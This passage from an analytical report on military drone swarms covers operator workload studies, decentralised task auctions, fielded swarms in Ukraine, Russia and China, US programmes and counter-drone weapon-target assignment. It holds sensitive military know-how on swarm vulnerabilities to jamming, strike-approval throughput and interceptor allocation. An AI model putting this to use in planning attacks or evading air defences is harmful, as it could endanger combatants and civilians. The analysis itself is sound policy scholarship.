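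On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots' awareness of the drones' condition averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their awareness of the inspection's progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. The larger fleets still inspected more points in total, about 198, 382 and 482 respectively, based on multiplying the average per drone by the number of drones.

With five drones, pilots often took over or rerouted individual drones to speed up the inspection, but with fifteen they mostly left the autopilot alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot was comfortable with five and thought ten would be close to the limit, but said of fifteen, "I only do in a simulator".

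Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used fan-out to choose the fleet sizes. In preliminary trials, an interaction took an average of 24.8 seconds, and they estimated that each drone would need one every 263 seconds. They divided 263 by 24.8, using a version of the formula without the added one, and got 10.6 drones. They called this an upper bound and considered five to ten more realistic. The result fits the formula fairly well if the aim is to keep drones busy. But with ten drones, the pilots had already lost track of much of the drones' condition, so a fan-out of ten doesn't mean that the operator knows what all ten are doing.

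With only six pilots, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 means nothing, and even the larger drop needs repeating. A seven-minute session is also too short to reveal fatigue. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and one commander reported considerable physical fatigue near the end of the longest ones. Xu and colleagues also noted that pilots may feel less at risk in a simulation, and that the task was a routine inspection, not a military operation.

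Much larger numbers come from simulations that don't test the operator. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a hierarchy of software agents coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a person sets the intent and constraints. That figure shows how many aircraft the software can coordinate, not how many a person can follow.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat loses members and may gain reinforcements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (April 2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online for two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

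When the number of drones changed only slightly from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, participants rated their workload the same or higher after a small decrease, and the same or lower after a small increase. The researchers concluded that some of the load from a larger swarm persists after it shrinks, and that people can adjust gradually to a growing one. When the number changed by eight or more, the difference in ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

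Hunt and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that a large change "shocks" the observer. That is a generous reading, since they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but the differences in workload shrank. The finding that accuracy dropped after a large increase seems more useful to an operator about to receive reinforcements. Spotting a missing colour is still very different from commanding a swarm. The researchers pointed out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

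Adding a second operator may not reduce the workload. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, the two commanders divided their part of the town between them. One said that this lowered the workload, but the other felt it had risen, because they had to warn each other of possible conflicts and work out whose command had caused something near the boundary. An experiment and a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which several operators shared a set of robots, suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. If so, the number of vehicles the fan-out formula allows per operator is too high.

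### Rovers, obstacles and lost links

Ground vehicles need attention in ways that aircraft do not. The rovers at Fort Campbell had to cope with kerbs, steps, barriers and drainage ditches, while the drones could climb above most obstacles. Vehicles of both kinds often blocked one another when many set off together, and they first tried to free themselves. If a drone stayed stuck, the commander could use a "Nudge" command to make it climb before planning a new route, but a rover could only look for a way round. One commander said that the best route the software found sometimes took a vehicle around the entire site.

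Getting a rover into an exact position was also slow. To disable a marker representing a hostile or a bomb, a vehicle had to come within range of the marker's Bluetooth signal without being disabled itself, and some markers required several vehicles at once. The commander had to allow for errors in the vehicles' satellite positions and in the marker's estimated position, and sometimes had to place a waypoint to within about two feet. The maze results suggest that this kind of terrain could matter a lot, since a moderate increase in obstacles nearly halved the fan-out of the best robots.

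Rovers do have the advantage of being able to stop. A rover that had finished its task waited in place for a new one. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so they had to return to the launch area whether or not the commander had time for them.

Even a commander with attention to spare cannot direct vehicles that have lost their radio link. The vehicles communicated over LTE, a type of mobile phone network, and needed a line of sight to the base station. They lost contact periodically, and those inside buildings had no link at all. On 17 November, network trouble held up the real vehicles for about an hour and a half. One commander recalled that at another point the team was "flying blind", still sending out vehicles even though the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

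Fan-out is based on averages and works best when vehicles fail one at a time, but jamming can stop many at once. In the FleetScape simulation, a drone that lost its satellite position while inspecting halted and needed its pilot, who took about 38 seconds to notice and deal with the problem. If jamming halted 20 such drones together, the last would wait about 12 minutes for help. A swarm meant to fight through jamming therefore needs vehicles that can recover without the operator, even if one person can handle it comfortably when little goes wrong.

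### Steering a swarm and approving its strikes

The studies by Adams, Hunt and Xu tested how well people supervise or monitor vehicles. No operator in these studies had to look at a possible human target and decide whether to kill.

OFFSET came closest, since its mock town contained both "hostiles" and "non-combatants". But these were visual tags, similar to QR codes, that the vehicles' cameras could easily read. The software looked up each tag's number and showed the matching symbol on the commander's display, so a correctly read tag left no doubt about what it stood for. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors or have to display a confidence level, and that either might add to the commander's workload.

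The commander also had little chance to check. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video from the vehicles not very useful outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. A symbol on a map is enough information to send a drone to survey a building, but weak grounds for approving a strike on the people inside.

One person might be able to approve a swarm's strikes even if they couldn't steer it, depending on how often the swarm finds a target. Suppose each of a hundred drones finds something to decide on every ten minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds (both figures are illustrative). Ten requests arrive per minute and one person can handle two, so the force needs at least five people to approve strikes. If the whole swarm finds only one target an hour, one person can spend several minutes on it while software keeps the drones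 moving.

Either way, the vehicle must be able to send its request. A rover inside a building at Fort Campbell could not have sent one. With a human in the loop, an armed rover in that position would have to hold its fire until it regained contact, even if its commander had plenty of time to respond.

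## How do swarms coordinate, and what has been fielded?

When the commander at Fort Campbell ordered a group of drones to survey a building, software chose the drones and each drone planned its own route. Every swarm needs a way to divide up work, and the method affects how much the vehicles can still do when their radios fail.

### Central planning and decentralised control

With central planning, every vehicle reports its position and condition to one computer, which assigns tasks and sends orders. This lets the computer look for the best plan for the whole group. But Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, point out that this arrangement concentrates communication, computation and authority in one place. If an enemy destroys the computer or jams its links, the vehicles get no new orders.

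With decentralised control, each vehicle decides what to do using its own sensors and information from the others. The simplest version imitates a flock of birds: each drone keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, roughly matches their speed and direction, and stays near the group. Hungarian researchers have designed a swarm of 100 drones on this principle, with no central controller, according to The Cipher Brief. Flocking rules keep the group together, but the vehicles need another way to divide up tasks, such as deciding which drone searches which field.

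"Decentralised" describes where the computing happens, not who approves a strike. A decentralised swarm can still have a human in the loop if each vehicle needs a person's approval before it fires, while a centrally planned swarm can fire without anyone's approval.

Either way, the vehicles need to share where each of them is, what it has found and which task it is doing. Small drones often do this over a mesh network, in which each radio can pass on messages for the others. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, built such a network for eight quadcopters flying outdoors. They found a centralised approach too unreliable with the small radios the drones could carry. In the version they flew, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts the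 box to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. The eight drones had no collisions.

One round of calculating, sending and checking took about half a second, of which the broadcast took some 300 to 500 milliseconds. Adding drones can make each round longer. Suppose all the drones share one radio channel and each broadcast occupies it for 40 milliseconds (an illustrative figure). Eight drones then need about a third of a second to update one another, but a hundred need four seconds, by which time the first drone's four-second forecast has expired. A large swarm can avoid this delay if each drone listens only to its neighbours, but then no drone has information about the whole swarm.

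### An auction with three drones

Many decentralised swarms share out tasks by auction. A drone's bid is its estimate of how well it could do a task, such as how soon it could get there. In the simplest of the six methods that Lott and Honary compared, each vehicle bids for the task that suits it best, tells the others its bid, and gives the task up if it hears of a better one.

Suppose three drones have to search three areas. The table gives each drone's flight time to each area in minutes, and the drone with the shortest time wins the area.

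| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

In the first round, A bids 2 for North, B bids 3 for North, and C bids 5 for Centre. The drones exchange bids, which show that A can reach North sooner than B. B can't beat C's 5 minutes for Centre, so it bids 8 for South, which is unclaimed. After the drones exchange bids again, none has a better offer and all three have the same list (A to North, B to South, C to Centre), which is the "consensus" part of the method.

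The auction's plan is good but not the best available. Its three flights add up to 15 minutes, and the last drone arrives after 8. A central planner with all nine flight times would send A to Centre, B to North and C to South. Those flights add up to 13 minutes, and the last drone arrives after 6. The auction misses this plan because it gives A the nearest area without accounting for how much longer B must then fly.

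Some decentralised methods avoid the problem by having every vehicle collect the full table and solve it separately. Vehicles that have the same numbers and use the same procedure get the same answer. In Lott and Honary's tests with perfect communication, one such method needed a median of about 5 milliseconds of computation for ten targets. The slowest method, which repeatedly improves plans for the whole team by a kind of artificial evolution, needed about 1.3 seconds.

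### When a drone or a message is lost

If an enemy shoots down B just after it sets off for South, A and C still list B as going there. They can detect the loss only from B's silence, so the swarm needs a rule for how long to wait before treating a silent drone as lost. A and C can then hold a new auction for South. Suppose each search takes 10 minutes, and South is 9 minutes from North and 4 from Centre. A could finish its own area and reach South after 2 + 10 + 9 = 21 minutes, and C could do so after 5 + 10 + 4 = 19. C wins the auction and reaches South 11 minutes later than planned, without any help from an operator.

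The waiting time is hard to choose because B may only have flown behind a hill. If A and C assume too soon that B is lost, B and C will both search South, but if they wait too long, South will go unsearched. Searching an area twice wastes some battery, but a duplicated strike could kill people who arrived after the first one. A person who approved a strike by B would also need to know in advance whether the approval passes to C.

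Lost messages cause similar trouble even when all three drones are intact. If B never hears A's bid for North, both of them fly there, and South gets no drone. Relaying messages makes this much less likely. If each message has a 20% chance of getting lost and C passes on what it hears from A, B misses the bid only when the direct message fails (20%) and the two-step route through C also fails (36%), which happens about 7% of the time. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a jammer close to B would block both routes at once.

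Lott and Honary simulated four robots visiting ten targets under 25 communication conditions, including random losses, losses in bursts and signals that fade with distance. When the robots had to agree on a plan before setting off, two methods for assigning targets gave workable and stable assignments in every condition. Three others failed to do this as communication got worse, including the more elaborate auction, in which each robot claims several tasks in order. The first two methods let each robot work out much of the team's plan for itself, so they probably depend less on any single message.

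Claiming several tasks ahead is also riskier when messages are lost, because each lost message can then leave more outdated claims in place. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) reports that, for some methods, total travel under message loss was lowest when robots planned two tasks ahead and rose when they planned further.

These simulations are easier than a battlefield in at least one way. Lott and Honary's robots warned one another before moving into a square, and those warnings always arrived, even when the simulation discarded other messages. On a battlefield, jamming would affect the warnings too.

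### Why large swarms are hard to predict and test

Each drone in the auction follows a few simple rules, but it is still hard to tell from the table where all three will end up. Predicting the outcome gets harder very quickly as drones are added. If each drone can do one of five things (searching, travelling, waiting and so on), three drones have 125 possible combinations, ten have nearly 10 million, and the figure for a hundred has 70 digits. The result also depends on the order in which messages arrive, which can change between runs. Testers can try only a tiny share of these cases.

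Small differences in computing time can change what a drone does. Phillips and colleagues calculated the boxes for the same two drones twice, with the same starting data. When the computer had one millisecond, the boxes were crude and overlapped, so the drones appeared to risk a collision. With 50 milliseconds, the boxes were tighter and the apparent risk disappeared. A drone whose processor is busy with something else could therefore swerve when an identical drone would fly straight on, forcing its neighbours to react.

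Simulation can cover many more cases than flight tests, but its results don't carry over exactly to real robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) tested a swarm in a simple simulator, in a more detailed one and on real robots, and measured how often a robot strayed into a zone around a fire exit. The rates differed between the two simulators, and between the detailed simulator and the real robots. Some of these differences came from how the programmers had built each version. In the simple simulator, for example, a robot that had picked something up originally went straight back to searching, with no separate step for dropping it off.

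Researchers rarely test swarms in real outdoor flights. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on swarm control, verification or task management, and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% involved more than three aircraft. Their own trials with eight drones were therefore large for the field, though officials talk about swarms of hundreds.

An enemy creates situations that the testers didn't think of. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that a static target such as an airfield is much easier for a swarm than a moving force, and asked whether the swarm would be "intelligent enough to adapt" if something changed. The unpredictability also weakens human supervision. A person on the loop can stop a swarm, but must first recognise that something is wrong, which is hard if nobody can say exactly how the swarm would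 normally behave.

### Group attacks in Ukraine

Public accounts of swarms mix combat, tests and publicity, so the table separates them. The V2U entry is based on CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), and the others on The Cipher Brief's late-2025 survey of drone swarms.

| Example | Reported size | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer | 3 to 8 drones at a time, more than 100 uses | Combat |
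| Ukraine's "Spider Web" attack on Russian air bases, June 2025 | More than 100 drones | Combat, with heavy human direction |
| Russia's V2U attack drone | No figures | Combat, with the degree of autonomy in doubt |
| Flight through a bamboo forest, China, 2022 | Dozens of drones | Test with no opposition |
| Jiu Tian drone carrier, China, 2024 | Up to 100 small drones on board | Publicity at an air show |
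| Saab's swarm programme, Sweden, 2025 | 100 drones under simultaneous control | Announcement of a planned capability |

The usual drone strike in Ukraine is not a swarm attack. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. CSIS counts three to six people for each FPV drone that hits a target: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors and electronic warfare, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the engagement. Several drones attacking together can share some of these people, but each drone still needs its own pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer.

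The Swarmer flights are the best evidence of real swarming in combat. Steckler writes that the Ukrainian groups still operate under at least one pilot's control, and that the technology is immature and vulnerable to electronic warfare. The Cipher Brief, which took the figures for the flights from The Wall Street Journal, therefore goes too far in describing the new tactics as leaving humans "almost entirely out of the loop". In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomy software, called the state of swarming "overstated". His company sells guidance modules for individual drones, so his opinion is not neutral, but it fits the small numbers. One pilot controlling eight coordinating drones is a large improvement on one pilot per drone, but it is still far from one person controlling a hundred.

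Spider Web was much bigger, but it was a mass attack in which people directed the drones. It shows that an attacker with enough pilots can do great damage without solving the coordination problem, if the target isn't expecting the attack.

The autonomy that has made the most difference so far works on single drones. Ukrainian companies sell software that keeps a drone heading for a target the pilot has already selected, even if jamming cuts the link on the final approach. Steckler cites an earlier CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The software compensates for a lost connection, not for slow human decisions. Many units instead control their drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot stays in control throughout the flight.

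### Russia's V2U and the meaning of "fully autonomous"

CSIS gives two answers to whether anyone has gone further. It first says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which it means a drone that can take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. CSIS considers Russia the closest, with the V2U, which it calls fully autonomous. Later in the same report, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

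The two passages are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means something less than "end-to-end", which it might. A drone that flies to an area, matches what it sees against a library of vehicles and dives at the first match would be an autonomous weapon system, but it wouldn't be autonomous end-to-end if somebody else had planned its route and method of attack. But CSIS doesn't describe a V2U strike of this kind or say how many there have been, and the stronger wording comes in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting with autonomy. Steckler, writing in August 2026, says that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot.

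Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers that can run AI models, so the hardware for some onboard target recognition exists. But Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and the drone may also have to tell a working tank from one that is already destroyed.

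### Ground vehicles and shared software

Unmanned ground vehicles are in regular use in the war. CSIS describes operations that combine them with air and sea drones to evacuate casualties, carry supplies, and lay and clear mines. Steckler counts the ground vehicles among the unmanned systems there, and describes the vast majority of these systems as "far from autonomous". Mixed groups of air and ground vehicles have therefore reached the battlefield, but their operators do most of the coordinating.

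Ukrainian crews do much of their coordination through Delta, battle-management software that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians on one map and helps units track whose drone is where. It began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. CSIS considers this software more important than the drones, since Ukraine fields about 400 types of them and uses hundreds of thousands every month. Delta gives crews a shared picture, much as a radio network does for the drones in a swarm. The crews can then divide up the work themselves, which is slower than an auction between drones but keeps a person involved in every strike.

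### Demonstrations in China

China has the industry to build far more drones than Ukraine or Russia. It makes about 70% of the world's commercial drones, according to The Cipher Brief, and Bendett thought its manufacturing capacity could let it launch 10,000 medium-range drones at an American carrier group early in a war over Taiwan.

The evidence on coordination is thinner. The drones in the bamboo forest navigated between the stalks without hitting them, which is a real achievement, but nobody was jamming them or shooting at them. The Jiu Tian is an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that can reportedly carry its load of small drones more than 4,000 miles, but carrying and releasing a hundred drones doesn't require them to work together afterwards. Neither example shows how many drones one Chinese operator could direct in combat. The Fort Campbell trials are much better evidence on one-person control.

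### From Replicator to one operator for a mixed fleet

The United States plans very large swarms but has so far had trouble buying the drones. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of affordable drones within two years and to learn how to buy them faster. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported that senior Pentagon officials were still calling it on schedule in January 2025. Steckler found that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that circle until they have a target. They cost roughly $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine.

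Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own and took its money from the military services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. These problems were unrelated to how drones coordinate. The Pentagon paid Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero for prototype software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed vehicles, but the military has received only hundreds of drones, so software for thousands isn't much use to it.

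The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. CSIS puts the group's first budget at $225 million and its request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the group, along with swarming software and most smaller unmanned vehicles, under a single portfolio manager. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), concedes that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The manager must buy the systems quickly but also oversees their operational tests and can stop the fielding of any of them, so the same office will be under pressure to deliver swarms and responsible for holding back any that aren't ready.

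The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the programme closest to one person directing a swarm. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies, launched it with DAWG and the Navy on 13 January 2026 as a competition with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a fleet of vehicles from different makers. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wanted commanders to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without "clicking through menus".

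The software has to interpret much of an order like that. If a commander says to clear a ridge by noon and stay away from the village, the software has to work out what counts as clearing the ridge and how near the village is too near. Donovan also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. That is hard to achieve, since experienced pilots in the FleetScape study already lost track of much of their drones' condition when they supervised ten.

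On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, which it said enables a single operator to direct a mixed fleet in several domains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which summarises the statement, gives no number of vehicles, error rate or measure of the operator's workload. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, the announcement is evidence only that the Pentagon wants one operator to be able to direct such a fleet.

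### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. It is to have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service, such as buying equipment, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A command of this type needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress doesn't pass any.

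The command addresses a problem CSIS had identified a few months earlier. Each American service was building its own software to connect its forces, and each drone maker was supplying control software that worked only with its own products. A mixed swarm can't hold an auction if its vehicles can't read one another's bids. But the services are still setting up their own organisations. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech.

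Project Agincourt's leaders intend to judge success by how quickly a scalable solution to a battlefield problem is fielded, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That should help with the delays that held back Replicator, but speed is a poor measure for swarm software, whose worst faults may appear only when many drones operate together or under jamming.

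### Carnegie's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example. The table gives one illustration from the paper for each group.

| Barrier | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small, cheap drones can't carry the sensors, computers and batteries that good autonomy needs |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for about a decade, although units had begun to leave the Shadows behind |
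| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer put the cost of building drones in the United States at 100 times that of building them abroad, because of limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter flew a year after its contract, then took six more years to gain clearance for operations |
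| Integration | A warship captain facing the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update for fear of relying on it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in some periods and up to an hour in others |

Steckler expects that a major war with a country like China would lower most of these barriers by bringing money and political will. But building factories, securing a supply of parts that doesn't depend on China, and training units would still take time, possibly more than the war allowed. The paper recommends modernising two of the barriers, testing and oversight, rather than removing them, arguing that soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its central testing office and 80% to the office's budget.

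Only the last of the eight barriers in the table concerns human approval. If the Pentagon dropped that requirement, it would still have to overcome the other seven to build a working swarm. The waiting times are also a poor measure of how fast a person can decide. Pilots reported the five-minute waits from Iraq in the early 2000s and the hour-long ones from Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler attributes such differences to the rules of engagement, since ground commanders give permission fairly quickly under permissive rules and more slowly under strict ones. A military that wants faster drone strikes could cut much of that wait by changing who has to give permission and when, while still leaving the decision to a person.

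## What does it take to stop a mass drone attack?

To stop a mass drone attack, defenders have to detect the drones, tell them apart from everything else in the sky, match a weapon to each one, fire, and fire again at any that survive. If a human is in the loop, that person gives approval between matching and firing. Faster approval helps only if the defenders can use the time it saves, which depends largely on their sensors and how many interceptors they have left.

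### Detecting drones and sorting them from birds

Small drones are hard to detect mainly because they reflect little of a radar's energy. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar on a 10-metre mast has a clear line to a drone flying at 50 metres from about 42 km away. That would give 14 minutes' warning of a drone travelling at 50 m/s, but the echo is usually too weak at that range. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so detection range varies with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section (roughly, how large it appears on radar). A radar that can detect a light aircraft of 1 square metre at 40 km can detect a drone of 0.01 square metres at only about 13 km, which cuts the warning to just over four minutes. Hills and buildings often shorten it further.

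Doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power. A second radar 10 km further out in the direction of the attack adds 200 seconds of warning, far more than anyone could save by approving a shot faster. But its data have to reach the crew with the weapons. Collins (2026), director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that American command software had made this possible in the Middle East, letting ships and missile batteries engage targets far beyond the range of their own radars.

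Many of the objects on the screen won't be attackers. A large bird can have about the same radar cross-section as a small drone. Defence software often combines a model that classifies the object with one that estimates its intent from its path and its distance from the defended area (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, 2026).

Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when birds outnumber drones. Suppose 40 drones approach through 400 birds, and the software flags 95% of the drones but also 5% of the birds. That makes 38 drones and 20 birds. If the defence fires automatically at everything flagged, about a third of its first shots will be at birds. A person with a good camera could reject many of the birds, so a human check can save ammunition if there is time for it.

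Decoys are harder to reject because they are real drones, only cheap and without warheads. Defenders have to shoot at both decoys and armed drones unless a sensor can distinguish them. Shooting at a friendly aircraft such as a helicopter is a much more serious mistake than wasting an interceptor on a bird, because it can kill the crew.

### Matching weapons to drones

Once the defenders know which objects to shoot at, they have to decide which weapon should fire at which drone. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In the basic version that Pytlak and colleagues describe, each weapon fires once, and the aim is to make the expected loss as small as possible:

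> Expected loss = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value at stake if drone j gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys drone j. The exponent xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at drone j and 0 if it doesn't. For each drone, the formula multiplies together the chances that each shot fails, then multiplies the result by Vⱼ. It then adds up the results for all the drones.

Suppose a gun, a missile and an interceptor drone protect a base from three attackers. The table gives each weapon's chance of destroying each attacker.

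| | Drone 1, heading for the fuel depot (value 10) | Drone 2, heading for a radar (value 6) | Drone 3, heading for a car park (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Missile | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Interceptor drone | 70% | 30% | 40% |

If each crew picks the drone its weapon is most likely to hit, the gun fires at drone 3, and the missile and interceptor drone both target drone 1. Nobody fires at drone 2, and the expected loss is 0.3 + 6 + 0.2 = 6.5.

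If the crews agree to attack a different drone each, their best option is to aim the missile at drone 1, the gun at drone 2 and the interceptor drone at drone 3. That reduces the expected loss to 3.4. The best plan overall is to attack drone 1 with both the missile and the interceptor drone, fire the gun at drone 2 and leave drone 3 alone. The expected loss is then 0.3 + 1.8 + 1 = 3.1.

A person could find this plan by hand, since there are only 27 possibilities. With ten weapons and ten drones, there are 10 billion. Pytlak and colleagues write that the basic version of the problem takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets. Faster methods start with a few promising combinations of weapons for each target and add another only if it could improve the overall plan. On a desktop computer, the fastest method they tested matched 100 weapons to 100 targets in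 about 0.02 seconds and 400 to 400 in about half a second.

These times are for standard test problems with known hit probabilities, whereas a real attack keeps changing. Pytlak and colleagues therefore solve the problem again after each round of firing, using the weapons and targets that remain. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) also recomputes the pairings at each step, limiting them to attackers that a defender can reach within that step. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), the first pairing is provisional. Several defending drones may chase the same attacker, but each additional one adds a smaller reward to the calculation, which makes the software less likely to send too many.

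None of these methods requires the software to fire the weapons itself. It can show a complete plan in well under a second and wait for a person to approve it. People also have to rate how important each site is to protect. If somebody rates the car park too low because they forgot about the barracks next to it, the software will quickly produce a plan that gives that area too little priority.

### Crews that match by hand

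In 1975 the US Army tested how well people do this job without such software. Its crews worked in the command van for a group of Hawk and Hercules anti-aircraft missile units. One operator identified simulated aircraft, and another assigned a missile unit to each hostile one. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) reports that, across 383 complete responses from six nights, identifying a hostile aircraft and assigning a unit to it took 208 seconds on average, long enough for a drone at 50 m/s to cover more than ten kilometres.

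Larger attacks affected the two jobs differently. Identification took about two seconds longer for each additional aircraft in a wave. The operators assigning weapons tended to become overloaded at only eight aircraft, and with 16 they took an average of 176 seconds for each. In still larger waves their time fell to about 100 seconds, but in waves of 25 or more the crews completed an assignment for only about 49% of the aircraft they had identified, compared with about 70% in smaller waves. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the operators had started making faster but poorer choices.

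The 208 seconds is a poor estimate of how fast a crew would be today. The consoles were prototypes, the crews had about three weeks to get used to them and no formal training, and the sessions ran between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Jorgensen and Strub also thought the completion rates might be too low, because the operators received extra instructions during the exercise. A more useful finding than the times is that operators performed worse as the attack grew, even with far fewer than a hundred targets.

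Some of the delay also came from how the crew worked together. Assigning weapons took an average of 131 seconds when the officer stood behind the operators and gave instructions. When the officer sat at the console and assigned the weapons directly, it took an average of 92 seconds, with no added automation.

The van's software could already assign weapons automatically. Jorgensen and Strub expected crews to work by hand until they were overloaded, then switch to automatic while continuing to watch and override. They thought an officer with enough time would probably choose better than the software, because the officer could consider more of the situation. This is still a reasonable argument for keeping people involved in defending against small attacks, though the software is much better than it was in 1975.

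### How much better matching is worth

The worst mistake is for several crews to fire at the same drone while others get through untouched. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, calculated the effect for identical interceptors fired all at once. If 18 interceptors with a 90% chance of success each go to a different one of 20 drones, an average of 3.8 drones survive. If each interceptor picks its drone at random, 8.7 survive. Real crews don't choose at random, but crews who can't talk to one another may come close.

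Once defenders no longer aim two weapons at the same threat by accident, better matching of weapons to threats helps them less. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, simulated 20 mixed threats, ten of them ordinary drones, against 15 weapons that could each fire once. The older rule they tested, which dealt with the closest threat first, destroyed an average of 5.9 threats. A method that also accounted for the chance of a hit, the time remaining and the cost destroyed 6.5, about 11% more, but more than 13 of the 20 threats still got through.

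The shortage of usable weapons mattered more. Even the better method could assign only about 11 of the 15 weapons, presumably because the others couldn't reach any threat in time. About 59% of shots succeeded, so one equally good shot at each of the 20 threats would have destroyed nearly 12. Starý and colleagues used generic figures for the weapons, so the exact numbers don't describe any real defence, but better planning can't make up for having about nine fewer shots than threats.

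### Firing again

Defenders use fewer interceptors if they can check the result of one shot before firing another. Suppose ten drones attack and each shot has a 70% chance of success. If the defenders fire two interceptors at every drone straight away, they use 20 and an average of 0.9 drones survive. If they fire one at each drone, an average of three survive. Firing a second interceptor at each survivor reduces that average to 0.9, and the defenders use an average of only 13 interceptors.

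Firing one interceptor at each drone, then firing again at those that survive, takes longer because the crew has to wait for the first interceptors to arrive, see what they hit and approve the next round. If there isn't time, the crew has to fire two at each drone from the start. Faster approval can therefore save ammunition, which officials rarely mention when they argue for automation. As with missiles, the crew can get the same benefit by approving follow-up shots in advance.

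### When faster approval changes the result

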